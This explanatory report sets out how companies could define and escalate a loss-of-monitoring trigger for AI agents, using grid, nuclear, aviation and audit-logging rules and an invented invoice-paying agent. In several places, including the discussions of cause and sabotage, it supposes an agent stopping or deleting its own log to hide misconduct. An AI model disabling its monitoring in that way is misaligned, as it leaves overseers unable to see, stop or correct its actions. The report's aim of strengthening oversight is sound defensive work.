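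Even after the danger has passed, missing records can keep a company from learning which weakness to fix or whether data was stolen. In its 2026 report, Sophos could attribute 42% of root causes only to compromised credentials, and it says that too many cases lacked the telemetry to show how the attackers obtained them. Sophos confirmed data theft in just under 50% of ransomware cases and considered it possible in another 4%, an uncertainty it blames mostly on missing firewall logs. Sophos sells monitoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its investigators had no obvious reason to leave their own cases unsolved.

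Suppose the invoice company's agent made 40 payments during the two hours, evenly spread, and a clerk who costs 40 euros an hour needs ten minutes to check each one against the bank's record and the original invoice. Checking them all would take nearly seven hours. If someone restores the log at 14:30, only ten payments need checking by hand, which saves five hours, or 200 euros. This saving does not depend on any estimate of misconduct, but it does assume that the company would check the payments.

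*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes a broader standard, under which an AI system is safer if its errors remain visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. By that standard, the outage has made the agent less safe even if all 40 payments were correct. If one had been wrong, the company would have found the error later and had less evidence to show the supplier.

### When a response is worth its cost

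The company can combine these considerations in a simple rule, which is to escalate when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of misconduct given the outage, *L* is the loss that a prompt response would avoid, and *C* is the cost of responding. *L* excludes money that has already gone and money that the company could recover just as easily the next morning.

Suppose a prompt response would avoid a loss of 200,000 euros. If the outage raises the chance of misconduct to 1%, the rule justifies spending up to about 2,000 euros. If the outage is not evidence either way, the chance stays at 0.01% and the rule justifies only 20 euros, which would barely cover the time for a phone call to the finance director. With the invented figures, an agent that runs around the clock would have about 18 hours of outage a year, and one of those hours would contain misconduct roughly every six years.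 The company would therefore respond about a hundred times for each real case of misconduct.

The 20 euros do not include the cost of the lost records. If a response at 14:30 also saves 200 euros of checking, the company should be willing to spend up to 220 euros on it, even when it has no reason to suspect anyone. That amount rises if the monitor would also have blocked honest mistakes. Most of the case for responding quickly to a routine outage therefore comes from lost records and ordinary errors rather than the risk of misconduct.

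What the agent can do matters as much as the outage. The losses in this table are invented too, and it leaves out the cost of lost records:

| System during the outage | Chance of misconduct | Loss a prompt response avoids | Justified spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent that can reach its own log | 1% | €200,000 | €2,000 |
| Same agent, with outages unrelated to misconduct | 0.01% | €200,000 | €20 |
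| Same agent as in the first row, but payments wait until evening and staff can cancel them | 1% | €10,000 | €100 |
| Agent that drafts letters for a clerk to sign | 1% | €500 | €5 |
| Agent that administers the company's servers | 1% | €5,000,000 | €50,000 |

Greater autonomy increases the avoidable loss because the agent can do more before a person has to approve anything. The clerk who signs the letters also provides monitoring that still works. Speed matters more when actions are irreversible. If staff can cancel payments until the evening, a call at 14:30 achieves little more than one at 17:00. Privileges affect both the avoidable loss and the chance of misconduct. An agent with access to the servers can do more damage and can also switch off its own log, which makes an outage stronger evidence of misconduct. The table keeps the chance of misconduct at 1% for such an agent, which is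 probably too low.

Gomez and colleagues set a stricter test. They would escalate before any confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and no single party can see both the path to harm and the harm itself. A 1% chance of losing 200,000 euros is not probable enough to meet this test. But their framework is for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, so its threshold should be much higher than the one for a phone call within a company. The expected-cost rule has an advantage over a fixed probability threshold because it can justify responding to an unlikely event if the loss would be large enough.

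### How far to trust the numbers

The rate of misconduct is the least reliable number in the calculation, and a company could get almost any answer by choosing it. If the rate is one hour in a million instead of one in 10,000, and the ratio stays at 100, the rule justifies 20 euros instead of 2,000. If the rate is one in 100, the chance of misconduct during an outage rises to about 50% and the rule justifies roughly 100,000 euros.

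According to *The fair reward problem* (2019), nuclear engineers, unlike engineers in most other industries, have safety models of individual plants that are detailed enough to compute the probability of core damage given a hazardous condition. They can also draw on hundreds of significant precursors, which are accident sequences that began but stopped short of the worst outcome. No company that deploys AI agents has a comparable model. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

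According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the agents, and none set off an alert of the highest severity. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one moderate alert in 20,000 runs. This rate counts alerts per run, not misconduct per hour, but it makes 1 in 10,000 seem a sensible starting point for a similar agent.

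These figures, which OpenAI published in March 2026, would have been a bad guide to other agents. Four months later, the attack on Hugging Face came from a kind of research that the monitoring behind them did not cover. Any rate a company measures reflects only the systems it monitors and the misconduct its monitors catch, so it may be badly wrong for everything else.

The rule is more useful for working out how likely misconduct must be to justify a response. If a call to the finance director costs 50 euros and a prompt response would avoid a loss of 200,000, the call is worthwhile when the chance of misconduct is above 1 in 4,000. The company only needs to know whether the chance is above that threshold. If the chance was 1 in 10,000 before the outage, the call is justified when an outage is about 2.5 times as likely in hours with misconduct as in normal ones. The ratio at the Jersey City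 monitor was higher than that. If stopping the agent costs 1,500 euros in late fees and staff time, the ratio has to be about 75. Weak evidence can therefore justify a phone call, but stopping the agent requires much stronger evidence or a much larger potential loss.

The calculation also treats each outage as if it were the first. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws a lesson for AI from the safety researchers Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson: systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when people are under pressure to cut costs, and leading indicators can reveal the drift before an accident. If the invoice company's outages rise from 18 hours a year to 60, each one may still be harmless, but the trend suggests the company is neglecting its monitoring. Staff easily miss such a trend. *From emergence to recoverability* describes how hospital workers who cannot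 see the state of their software treat intermittent errors as local nuisances and work around them.

An outage is also only one of the conditions that can combine to cause an accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that accidents arise from several causes together rather than from a simple chain of earlier failures, and that many happen when every part of a system works as intended. A company that watches only for outages would miss accidents of that kind. If causes combine in this way, the same outage can be more dangerous on one day than on another. Suppose someone at the invoice company raised the agent's payment limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros on the morning of the outage. An engineer who knows this has good reason to call the finance director sooner, even though the log failed in the same way last month.

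## Loss of monitoring in power grids, nuclear plants, aviation and audit logging

American nuclear plants have written guidance for coincidences like the raised payment limit. If a control room loses some of its readings for 15 minutes during a sudden reactor shutdown, the plant declares an emergency. The same loss when nothing else was wrong also counted as a minor emergency until the industry's latest guidance dropped it. Power grids, aviation and audit logging have similar rules, which apply even when nobody knows of any harm.

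### The blackout of August 2003

At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The software was supposed to alert the control room when a line or other equipment failed. According to btw.media, which draws on the official investigation, the power system was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05. At 15:05:41 a tree disabled the first of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines. Over the next hour more lines failed, the voltage fell and power shifted onto other lines, until an uncontrollable cascade of failures spread across the region. The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

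The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated the blackout. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy's operators received no new alarms after 14:14 but took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect that the alarm software had failed. They therefore began to suspect this at 15:44 or later, at least 38 minutes after the first line went out. The Los Angeles Times reports that the failed alarm left them unaware that three high-voltage lines were out, and that they took no action that might have contained the outage.

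NERC argues that if the operators had known their monitoring had failed, they could have warned neighbouring companies and MISO, the grid operator for the Midwest, to watch FirstEnergy's lines more closely. No specific procedure required such a warning. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists among the causes that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep its operators continually aware of whether their critical monitoring tools were working. FirstEnergy also did not routinely use an effective contingency analysis, which calculates whether the grid could survive the loss of another line.

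The alarm failure was only one cause of the blackout. The btw.media article warns against reducing a long chain of failures in planning, maintenance, monitoring and coordination to one defective program, and a working alarm would not have kept the first line away from the tree. But the timing matters to the choice between a harm-based and a harm-independent trigger. If FirstEnergy had been required to phone its neighbours whenever its alarms had been down for 30 minutes, the call would have been due at 14:44, about 21 minutes before the first line failed. A harm-based rule would have required nothing at that time, because the grid was still within its operating limits.

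It is uncertain whether 21 minutes of closer attention would have prevented the blackout. The call would also have depended on somebody noticing that the alarms had stopped, and nobody did. The operators took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. A harm-independent trigger therefore needs something like a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence indicates that monitoring may have failed.

In its letter presenting the final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) called first of all for mandatory reliability rules, with substantial penalties for companies that broke them.

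### The electricity rule

NERC's *Event Reporting* standard, EOP-004-4, requires grid operators in North America to report a "complete loss of monitoring or control capability" that lasts at least 30 continuous minutes at a staffed control centre. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the standard in January 2018. This requirement applies to organisations that run transmission lines, balance supply and demand, or oversee reliability across an area.

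The operator must send the report to NERC and to the other recipients listed in a plan it has to write beforehand. These may include the regional reliability body, the operator's own staff, law enforcement or a government agency. The deadline is 24 hours after the operator recognises that the event meets the threshold, or 16:00 on its next business day, whichever is later. If it recognises the loss at 17:00 on a Friday, it has until 16:00 on Monday, 71 hours later.

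The form only requires the operator to give the time, say whether the event began in its own system, and tick a box for the type of event. A written description is optional. In severe weather, or when several events happen at once, the operator may send whatever it knows and complete the report later. A report up to 24 hours late is the lowest of four grades of violation, and failing to report at all is the highest.

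Most of the other events on NERC's list involve physical trouble, such as cutting off at least 100 megawatts of customer demand in an emergency. But the list also includes events that can occur without anyone losing power, such as a suspicious device at a facility, an unplanned evacuation of a control centre for 30 minutes, or the loss of all voice and written communication for 30 minutes. NERC says it may use the reports for general awareness, to spot trends and to choose events to analyse further.

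The threshold is narrow because it requires a complete loss of monitoring. A control centre whose operators can still see half its lines does not meet it. Monitoring that returned for one minute in every half hour would never meet it either, even if operators could see nothing in between. FirstEnergy's failure might not count, because although NERC described the alarm software as a critical monitoring function, a control room with working displays and no alarms has arguably not lost all its monitoring.

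The deadline would also have made the report useless during the blackout. The deadline runs from when the operator recognises the loss of monitoring, so FirstEnergy's report would have been due the following afternoon at the earliest, when the region had already been dark for most of a day. Under the same rule, if the invoice company recognised its outage at 14:30 on a Tuesday, its report would be due at 16:00 on Wednesday, a full day after the log came back. Such a rule can help an authority learn from outages, but it can't replace the phone call to MISO.

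### The nuclear rules

American nuclear plants follow two overlapping sets of rules. One covers reporting non-emergency events to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the other covers when a plant must declare an emergency.

The reporting rule is 10 CFR 50.72, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. The 9 July 2026 text in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a plant to notify the NRC of any event that causes a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency or to respond or communicate off the site, such as the loss of a "significant portion of control room indication". The plant must report as soon as practical and within eight hours. According to eCFR, Part 53, a separate set of rules for commercial nuclear plants, has the same trigger and deadline.

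The NRC counts those eight hours from the event, while NERC counts from when the event is recognized. A plant that took 90 minutes to notice a failure, as FirstEnergy did, would have six and a half hours left to report it. This gives plants a reason to detect failures quickly, but a plant whose failure stays hidden for more than eight hours is in breach before it knows about the failure. The duty covers events that a plant discovers up to three years after they happen. The invoice company could hardly comply with such a duty if the systems its agent acts on keep logs for only 90 days.

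The NRC's term "major" is much less precise than NERC's threshold of 30 minutes of complete loss. The NRC published extra guidance on the term in 2014, and its *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii)* acknowledges that much of the earlier guidance depended on engineering judgement. However, "major" can cover partial failures, which NERC's threshold misses.

After the first call, the operator must immediately report any worsening of the plant's condition for as long as the event lasts. It must also pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so it has to tell the regulator about behavior it cannot explain even if every safety system is working.

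Emergencies have shorter deadlines and fall into four classes, which in rising order of severity are unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. After declaring any of them, a plant notifies state or local agencies and then immediately notifies the NRC, within an hour of the declaration at most. For an alert or higher, it must also switch on, within the same hour, a system that sends plant data to the NRC, so that the regulator doesn't depend on phone calls alone.

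Each nuclear plant has its own list of conditions for declaring an emergency, based on generic guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI asks plants to follow the generic text as closely as their design and location allow. Under the sixth revision of that guidance, an unplanned loss of control room indications for 15 minutes was an unusual event, and a significant transient (a large, sudden change in the plant's state) during the loss raised it to an alert. Unlike NERC's threshold, this one excludes scheduled maintenance, because the loss must be unplanned.

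In the seventh revision, NEI (2024) deleted the unusual event for lost indications. It argued that losing indications alone poses too little risk to justify an emergency declaration, since plants already have procedures for diagnosing the failure and working around it. It kept the alert for a loss during a transient. NEI has an interest in fewer declarations, but its argument is specific and applies only to emergency declarations. Staff still have to repair the instruments and find other ways to monitor the plant, and plants must still report a major loss to the NRC within eight hours.

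NEI also shortened the list of transients that turn lost indications into an alert. The sixth revision had five, including a drop in reactor power of more than 25%. The seventh keeps two, a sudden shutdown of the reactor and the activation of its emergency cooling. NEI judged the other three less dangerous. It also reasoned that operators would often have to search computer logs or chart recorders to work out when one of them had begun, and probably could not finish in time to declare the emergency. The problem is worse for AI agents, because if a trigger depends on a condition that staff can check only in the agent's log, they cannot check it once the log has failed.

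NEI allows a reading to be missing for longer when the reactor is already cold. The sixth revision classed an unplanned loss of cooling water lasting 15 minutes as an unusual event. NEI deleted this too, along with the minor losses of level monitoring it covered, because a cold reactor has plenty of water available and many workers on site around the clock. A prolonged loss of the water level reading can still lead to an alert.

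The seventh revision also contains a small example of backup monitoring. Plants declare an unusual event after an earthquake above a certain strength, which they normally measure with seismic instruments. NEI added a rule that when the instruments are out of service, a plant declares the event if people in the control room feel what may be an earthquake and the manager on duty can confirm it by some suitable means. The invoice company could similarly decide in advance which bank records a clerk should check when the monitor is down.

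### Aviation and audit logging

In aviation, a missed message can set off a response by itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, defines three phases called uncertainty, alert and distress, and missed communication can start them. Concern can therefore rise in steps while nobody knows whether the aircraft is in trouble or just has a broken radio.

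The computing rules are the closest to the invoice company's situation because they concern the failure of the log itself. Control AU-5 in NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, includes the option of shutting the system down when audit logging fails, an option that neither the grid rule nor the nuclear reporting rule includes. Requirement 10.7 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, also makes lost monitoring a trigger.

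| Rule | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: EOP-004-4 | Complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 continuous minutes | Report to NERC and others in the operator's plan within 24 hours of recognition or by 16:00 on the next business day, whichever is later |
| Nuclear: 10 CFR 50.72 | Major loss of emergency assessment capability, with no minimum duration | Report to the NRC within 8 hours of the event |
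| Nuclear: NEI 99-01, revision 6 | Unplanned loss of control room indications for 15 minutes | Unusual event; plant notifies state or local agencies, then the NRC within an hour of declaring it (revision 7 deletes this trigger) |
| Nuclear: NEI 99-01, revisions 6 and 7 | The same loss during a significant transient | Alert; same notifications, and plant data to the NRC within an hour |
| Aviation: ICAO phases | Missed communication | Uncertainty, alert or distress phase |
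| Computing: NIST AU-5 | Failure of audit logging | Optional shutdown |

### How often the nuclear trigger applies, and whether it helps

Nuclear plants often report losses of assessment, communication or response capability under the reporting rule. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* uses data from 2000 to 2022 to estimate that each reactor makes 0.778 such reports a year, or about one every 15 months. That is the highest rate among the 14 categories of non-emergency event and about a fifth of all reports. There are 54 operating plant sites, some with several reactors, so the NRC should expect at least 42 of these reports a year.

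The category also includes failures of communication lines and public warning systems, so not all of these cases involved operators who couldn't monitor their plant. The NRC also counted reports that plants later withdrew. The short reporting deadline probably causes some of those withdrawals. When NRC staff considered giving plants more time, they expected that some would then find they had nothing to report.

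The NRC staff proposed abolishing the category, along with five other reporting requirements. The proposal stems from a 2018 petition that asked the NRC to drop every non-emergency notification. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* describes the targeted reports as unimportant to safety, needing no prompt action from the NRC, or duplicating what other agency processes can track. The staff expected a final rule to take effect in 2026, but the requirement was still in force on 9 July 2026. A broader proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would also amend the part of the regulations that contains the requirement.

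This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that such reports are useful. After more than two decades of data, NRC staff concluded that the agency could give up the most common report without weakening the protection of the public. But they also told the Commissioners that eliminating some notifications could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's ability to keep track of significant events and make those events less visible to the public. Connecticut and Vermont indicated that they might require the reports themselves if the NRC stopped requiring them.

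By the NRC's totals, abolishing the six requirements would save plants only about $4 million over the remaining lives of all their reactors, or roughly $1,100 for each report avoided. (The same table lists 100 hours of work per report, which would cost $12,900 at the $129 an hour the NRC assumes for plant staff. That does not fit the total.) Because the savings are so small, the case for abolition rests mainly on how little the NRC does with the reports. An AI regulator that collected similar reports and never acted on them would have the same trouble justifying them, even if each one took a company only a few minutes.

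The NRC analysis measures the value of telling a regulator within eight hours, so it doesn't count against an operator's own alarm. The 2003 blackout is the relevant case for that alarm, because it concerns how much it matters to tell the control room and its neighbours at once.

### What carries over to AI agents

The time limits are too long for an AI system like the invoice agent, which takes 150 actions in NEI's 15 minutes and 300 in NERC's 30. It would have taken more than 500 in the 51 minutes between FirstEnergy's alarm failure and its first line outage. If a company copied the 30-minute threshold, its heartbeat check would detect a loss of monitoring within three minutes, but the rule would not apply for almost another half hour.

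Power systems, like AI agents, can change quickly. NERC's list of events includes the loss of 2,000 megawatts of generation within one minute. The 30-minute threshold in its monitoring rule determines which outages an operator reports the next day. The standard does not suggest that operators can safely wait that long before acting, so it would be a mistake to use the same threshold for escalation.

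Reactors also have an automatic system that normally keeps working when the displays fail and can shut the reactor down if pressure or temperature exceeds its limit. This is partly why NEI can treat lost indications as a minor matter. At the invoice company, the same program flags bad payments and blocks them, so one failure removes both functions. The only automatic protection left is the payment limit, which wouldn't stop a forged invoice for a smaller amount.

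Nuclear engineers know which events make lost indications dangerous because they understand how a reactor normally behaves and what a sudden shutdown does to it. NEI could cut its list of transients from five to two by arguing about the risk of each. Nobody has a comparable list for AI agents. A company can reasonably start with changes it already knows about, such as a higher payment limit, a new tool or an updated model, but it would be guessing how much each one matters.

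Even within the nuclear industry, records from one kind of equipment may not apply to another. The NRC staff left small modular and advanced reactors out of their estimates, partly because their data came from existing large reactors. AI systems differ from one another far more than reactors do, so one company's outage rate would be weak evidence of another's.

The number of operators also differs. The NRC oversees 54 licensed sites. Suppose 10,000 companies each ran an agent like the one in the example, with about 18 one-hour outages a year. A copy of NERC's rule would produce up to 180,000 reports annually, compared with the 42 or more that the NRC receives in its busiest category. Most would come from companies with no control room and nobody on duty at night. A trigger for AI would have to exclude most systems, probably based on their capabilities, or the authority would receive more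 reports than it could read.

Power companies also have to consider sabotage, and NERC requires reports of damage that someone may have caused on purpose. But an AI agent with access to its own log may be able to stop the logging, which a transmission line can't do to its alarm. This is an extra reason for suspicion when an agent's log stops, and the grid and nuclear thresholds don't account for it.

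The lesson that carries over best is to warn others when monitoring fails, which FirstEnergy never did. MISO and the neighbouring companies could still have watched the grid after FirstEnergy's alarms failed, if they had known to look. The invoice company's bank could help in a similar way. The company could call the bank at 14:30 and ask it to hold payments to new accounts until the monitor is back, even without knowing whether any of the agent's 300 actions had been wrong.

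## How a loss-of-monitoring trigger is defined

If the invoice company adopted the rule "Call the finance director when monitoring is lost," an engineer who found the log empty at 14:03 still wouldn't know whether to call. The monitor may be working even though the log isn't, a three-minute gap may be too short to matter, or a colleague may have taken the log down for maintenance. Anyone who writes such a rule has to settle about ten points like these.

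The author can set each one loosely, so that the company tolerates more before the rule applies, or strictly, so that it applies sooner. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, defines precision as the share of alerts that concerned something significant, and recall as the share of significant events that caused an alert. A strict rule tends to have poor precision because it catches harmless events, and a loose one tends to have poor recall because it misses dangerous ones. The events in this table are invented.

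| Choice | Loose version, and an event it misses | Strict version, and an event it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Which monitoring | Log and monitor must both fail. Misses a crashed monitor while the log faithfully records a forged invoice. | Any part counts. Catches a blank graph of response times. |
| Total or partial | Only a total loss counts. Misses one silent machine out of twenty, the only one that pays foreign suppliers. | Any missing record counts. Catches a network that drops one record in 10,000. |
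| How long | 30 minutes. Misses a 29-minute loss at an agent that makes 100 trades a second. | Any interruption. Catches a logging program that restarts in two seconds. |
| What the system can do | Only systems on a high-risk list count. Misses a letter-writing agent that someone connected to the bank last week. | Every AI system counts. Catches an outage at a spelling checker. |
| Backup monitoring | Any second record cancels the trigger. Misses a backup on the same full disk. | No backup counts. Catches an outage during which a second monitor checks every action. |
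| Planned maintenance | Announced work is exempt. Misses a 20-minute upgrade that takes six hours. | Nothing is exempt. Catches a four-minute restart that the finance director approved. |
| Cause | Only proven tampering raises the level. Misses an agent that stops its own log, which staff mistake for a bug. | An unknown cause counts as an attack. Catches a disk that fills up at 3:00, when nobody is there to explain it. |
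| Repeated short losses | Each loss counts separately. Misses a log that stops for 29 minutes of every half hour. | A second loss within a month counts. Catches two one-minute network faults. |
| Who declares the event | Only a senior manager. Misses an outage at night, while the manager is asleep. | Software alone. Catches a crash of the heartbeat receiver while the log works normally. |
| What ends it | Records arrive again. Misses the forged invoice from 14:20, which nobody has checked when the log returns at 16:00. | Someone has checked every unobserved action. Catches a harmless outage that stays open forever because one deleted draft is unrecoverable. |

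### Which monitoring, and how much of it

In 2019 a former employee of Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider of the American bank Capital One, copied data on more than 106 million people from the bank. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, includes the breach as a case study. Logs of the intrusion existed, but the bank had no automated detection to raise an alarm, and it learned of the breach from an outsider. The case didn't involve an AI system, but if a loss-of-monitoring trigger required both the log and the monitor to fail, Capital One would have counted as fully monitored.

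A company can avoid this by naming the jobs that monitoring has to do instead of the programs that do them. The invoice company needs to be able to stop a bad payment before the money leaves and to reconstruct afterwards what the agent did. If the trigger applies whenever either job becomes impossible, it covers a monitor that runs but flags nothing and a reviewer with 80 alerts waiting, but not the blank graph.

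A rule about jobs also covers records that arrive in full but are no longer good enough. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that a log of isolated events can obscure how an attack developed across several agents and tools. Similarly, if the invoice log still recorded every payment but no longer linked each one to the invoice that prompted it, nobody could reconstruct why the agent paid.

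The trigger must also refer to a written minimum level of monitoring, such as "the monitor checks every payment before release, and the log records every action". Without one, a company that has only ever logged one action in a thousand could leave the other 999 unlogged and never meet the definition of a loss. Falling below the minimum counts as a loss even if the cause is a setting that somebody chose.

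### Minutes and unobserved actions

The number of unobserved actions a time threshold allows depends on how often the system acts, though most people would probably write the next part of the rule in minutes. A 30-minute threshold lets the invoice agent take 300 unobserved actions, and it lets an agent that makes 100 trades a second make 180,000 trades. If the company also has a system that forecasts its cash needs twice a day, a 30-minute outage at a random time would coincide with a run about once in 24 times, so the same rule would usually raise an alarm about a system that had done nothing.

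Google advises against duration thresholds in alerts about failed requests to an online service, for two reasons that also apply to loss of monitoring. First, the required duration is the same however severe the failure is. If an alert requires an hour of failures, a total failure triggers it no sooner than one that affects 0.2% of requests. Second, the timer restarts whenever the service briefly recovers. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, so it never reaches a ten-minute threshold. The invoice log that stops for 29 minutes of every half hour would miss 13,920 of the agent's 14,400 daily actions without any gap reaching 30 minutes.

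Counting unobserved actions avoids most of this. A simple estimate is

*U* = *r* × *t* × *s*

where *r* is the number of actions per minute, *t* is the length of the loss in minutes and *s* is the share of actions that the monitoring misses. Half an hour of total loss at the invoice company gives 10 × 30 × 1 = 300. If the agent ran on twenty machines and one stopped sending records for ten hours, the result would be 10 × 600 × 0.05, which is also 300. The company can add up *U* over a week, so that short losses no longer disappear.

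The company can't count actions it can't observe, so it has to estimate *r*, perhaps from the agent's usual rate or from the developer's count of requests to the model. The usual rate may be too low, because a malfunctioning agent can speed up. If the invoice agent can take 60 actions a minute, it could take 300 in five minutes. A cautious company would use the highest rate the agent can reach and accept some extra alarms.

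A trigger based on a count of unobserved actions also needs a time limit. The forecasting system would take ten days to reach 20 such actions, which is too long to leave a broken log unattended. The trading agent would reach 20 in a fifth of a second, before any heartbeat could reveal the loss. Google describes services with a promised availability of 99.999%, where a total failure uses up the month's allowed downtime in 26 seconds. Many monitoring systems collect data less often than every 26 seconds. Google's solution is to design the service so that a total failure is extremely unlikely, because no alert would arrive in time. An operator of a very fast agent likewise can't rely on a trigger that involves a phone call.

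Google's solution starts from a target, called a service level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is an error budget, and engineers receive an alert when the service is using it up too quickly. The invoice company could similarly aim to observe 99.9% of its agent's actions. The agent takes 432,000 actions in 30 days, so the budget would be 432 unobserved actions. The two-hour outage leaves 1,200 actions unobserved, which uses up nearly three months' budget. With 18 hours of outage a year, the company would use about twice its budget in an average month.

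Google suggests alerting someone immediately when a service uses 2% of its budget in an hour, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days. For the invoice agent, 2% is about nine actions, or less than a minute of total loss, so it would reach that threshold before its heartbeat alarm could go off. Google's numbers are starting points for services whose customers notice errors, so there is no reason to expect them to fit here. Having two speeds of response is still useful, because a sudden large loss justifies a phone call, while a slow loss of records can be left to a ticket if someone will eventually read it.

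The 0.1% budget does not work for systems that run rarely. The forecasting system runs 60 times in 30 days, so its budget is 0.06 runs, and a single unobserved run exceeds it. Google suggests pooling small services but warns that the complete failure of one of them may then not count as significant. A company that pooled ten small agents could lose all monitoring of one while the combined figure stayed at 90%.

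### Permissions and backup monitoring

Two hundred unobserved actions are riskier from an agent that can move money than from one that drafts letters. The invoice agent made 40 payments among its 1,200 actions, so if it keeps to its usual mix, 200 actions include about seven payments. With a limit of 5,000 euros per payment, those can cost the company at most about 33,000 euros. If someone raises the limit to 50,000 euros, the same 200 actions can cost ten times as much, so the threshold should fall from 200 actions to 20 to keep the possible loss the same. This works only if the trigger reads the current limit from the payment system, because a list of high-risk agents written last year won't include a change made this morning.

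Some harm can't be measured in money. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends weighting severity by the field where a company uses the system, the people affected and the nature of the content. In its example, a model that gives wrong medical guidance presents a fundamentally different risk from one that gets trivia wrong. A hospital might reasonably set its threshold at one unobserved action for a system that recommends doses, and at a thousand for one that books rooms.

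Backup monitoring should make the trigger less sensitive only if it would work during the outage. It must not depend on the same disk, network or credentials as the main monitoring. It has to cover the actions that could do harm, and a person or program has to read it while the outage lasts. The bank's record of payments is independent of the invoice company's log, but a clerk who reads it the next morning can't stop a payment at 14:30.

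The company can measure how much its backup is worth by switching the main monitor off for a test and planting bad invoices. If *c* is the share that the backup catches in time, the count becomes

*U* = *r* × *t* × *s* × (1 − *c*)

If the backup catches 90% of mistakes (*c* = 0.9), 300 actions count as 30, because 300 actions under the backup should produce about as many uncaught mistakes as 30 unmonitored ones, assuming each action is equally likely to be bad. This count is only as accurate as the test used to measure *c*. If the backup checks payments but not e-mails, the company has to set *c* to zero for the e-mails.

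### Planned maintenance and unexplained causes

Exempting all planned work creates a gap that people can predict and exploit, as American cities did when they knew the schedule of their air monitors. An exemption should have a stated end, and someone other than the engineer doing the work should approve it. If the work overruns, the count of unobserved actions should include every action since the outage began. For a system that takes ten actions a minute, a half-hour upgrade that overruns would then enter its 31st minute with a count of 300 rather than zero.

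At 14:03, nobody will normally know why the log has stopped. Under the invented failure rates used earlier, about 99% of hours with an outage contain no misconduct, so a rule that treats every unexplained loss as an attack would nearly always be wrong. Waiting for proof is no better, because the proof may be in the missing records.

Certain signs justify the highest escalation level at once, such as a command to stop the log that came from an account the agent can use, or the deletion of selected older records, which a full disk would not cause. Without such signs, the company could raise the level by one step if technicians still can't explain the loss after an hour. The time limit gives them a reason to look for the cause instead of just restarting the log.

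### Who declares the event and what ends it

The Coalition for Secure AI has an AI engineer declare incidents and makes the incident commander, who leads the response, accountable for the declaration. This is sensible for most incidents, but when the log fails, the engineer may be the person whose update broke it, and may well prefer to repair it quietly.

Deadlines that start when an incident is declared add to the problem. Under Microsoft's readiness guidance, companies should be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. A team that waits an hour to declare one and then takes another hour to act has met the target, but by then the invoice agent has taken 1,200 actions. The deadline would be more useful if it started when monitoring was lost.

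After the June alert at OpenAI, on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. A numerical threshold leaves less room for that kind of judgement. Software can declare the lower escalation levels automatically, since a needless message to the agent's owner does little harm. People should be free to raise the level at any time but should have to give a written reason for lowering it. For the highest level, the software could ask a person to confirm within five minutes and treat no reply as confirmation.

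Google wants an alert to stop soon after the fault is fixed, because engineers begin to ignore alerts that continue for hours after a repair. It checks a second, shorter period, typically a twelfth of the main one, to see whether the fault continues. This is the right way to decide when to stop calling engineers, but the end of an outage doesn't show what happened during it, and the forged invoice from 14:20 is still in the accounts when the log returns at 16:00.

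The company therefore needs one condition for stopping the calls and another for closing the case. The calls can stop once a planted test invoice has passed through the whole chain, from the log to the reviewer. The case stays open until someone has checked the payments or signed a note listing what nobody can check any more. Microsoft's guidance adds a watch period with explicit criteria for ending it, because a single successful test can't verify a system whose behaviour varies. If the log fails again at 16:20, staff should treat it as the same event.

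### Severity in published AI frameworks

Published frameworks give limited help with these choices. The closest is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), which uses two criteria, observability and controllability. Observability is how well people can monitor a system's state, its data flows and the basis for its decisions in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour.

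The two criteria produce four combinations. The Institute calls a system that is both observable and controllable "Ideal", and describes one that is neither as the most dangerous. If staff can observe a system but not intervene, it is under "Limited Control". The invoice company at 14:30 can't observe its agent but can still switch it off, which the Institute calls "Limited Observation". The Institute expects companies in that position to overreact by shutting down everything, because they can't tell which part is at fault.

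However, the criteria grade how well prepared an organisation is, not how serious an event is. The book counts something as an "AI incident" only if the system's behaviour deviates from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation tolerates, so an empty log doesn't qualify. In each of the book's three scenarios, something visibly goes wrong first. In one, a warehouse starts an unauthorised shipment at night, and missing records then stall the investigation. A company could still turn the criteria into a trigger by treating a move from "Ideal" to "Limited Observation" as an event, and a move to the most dangerous group as an emergency.

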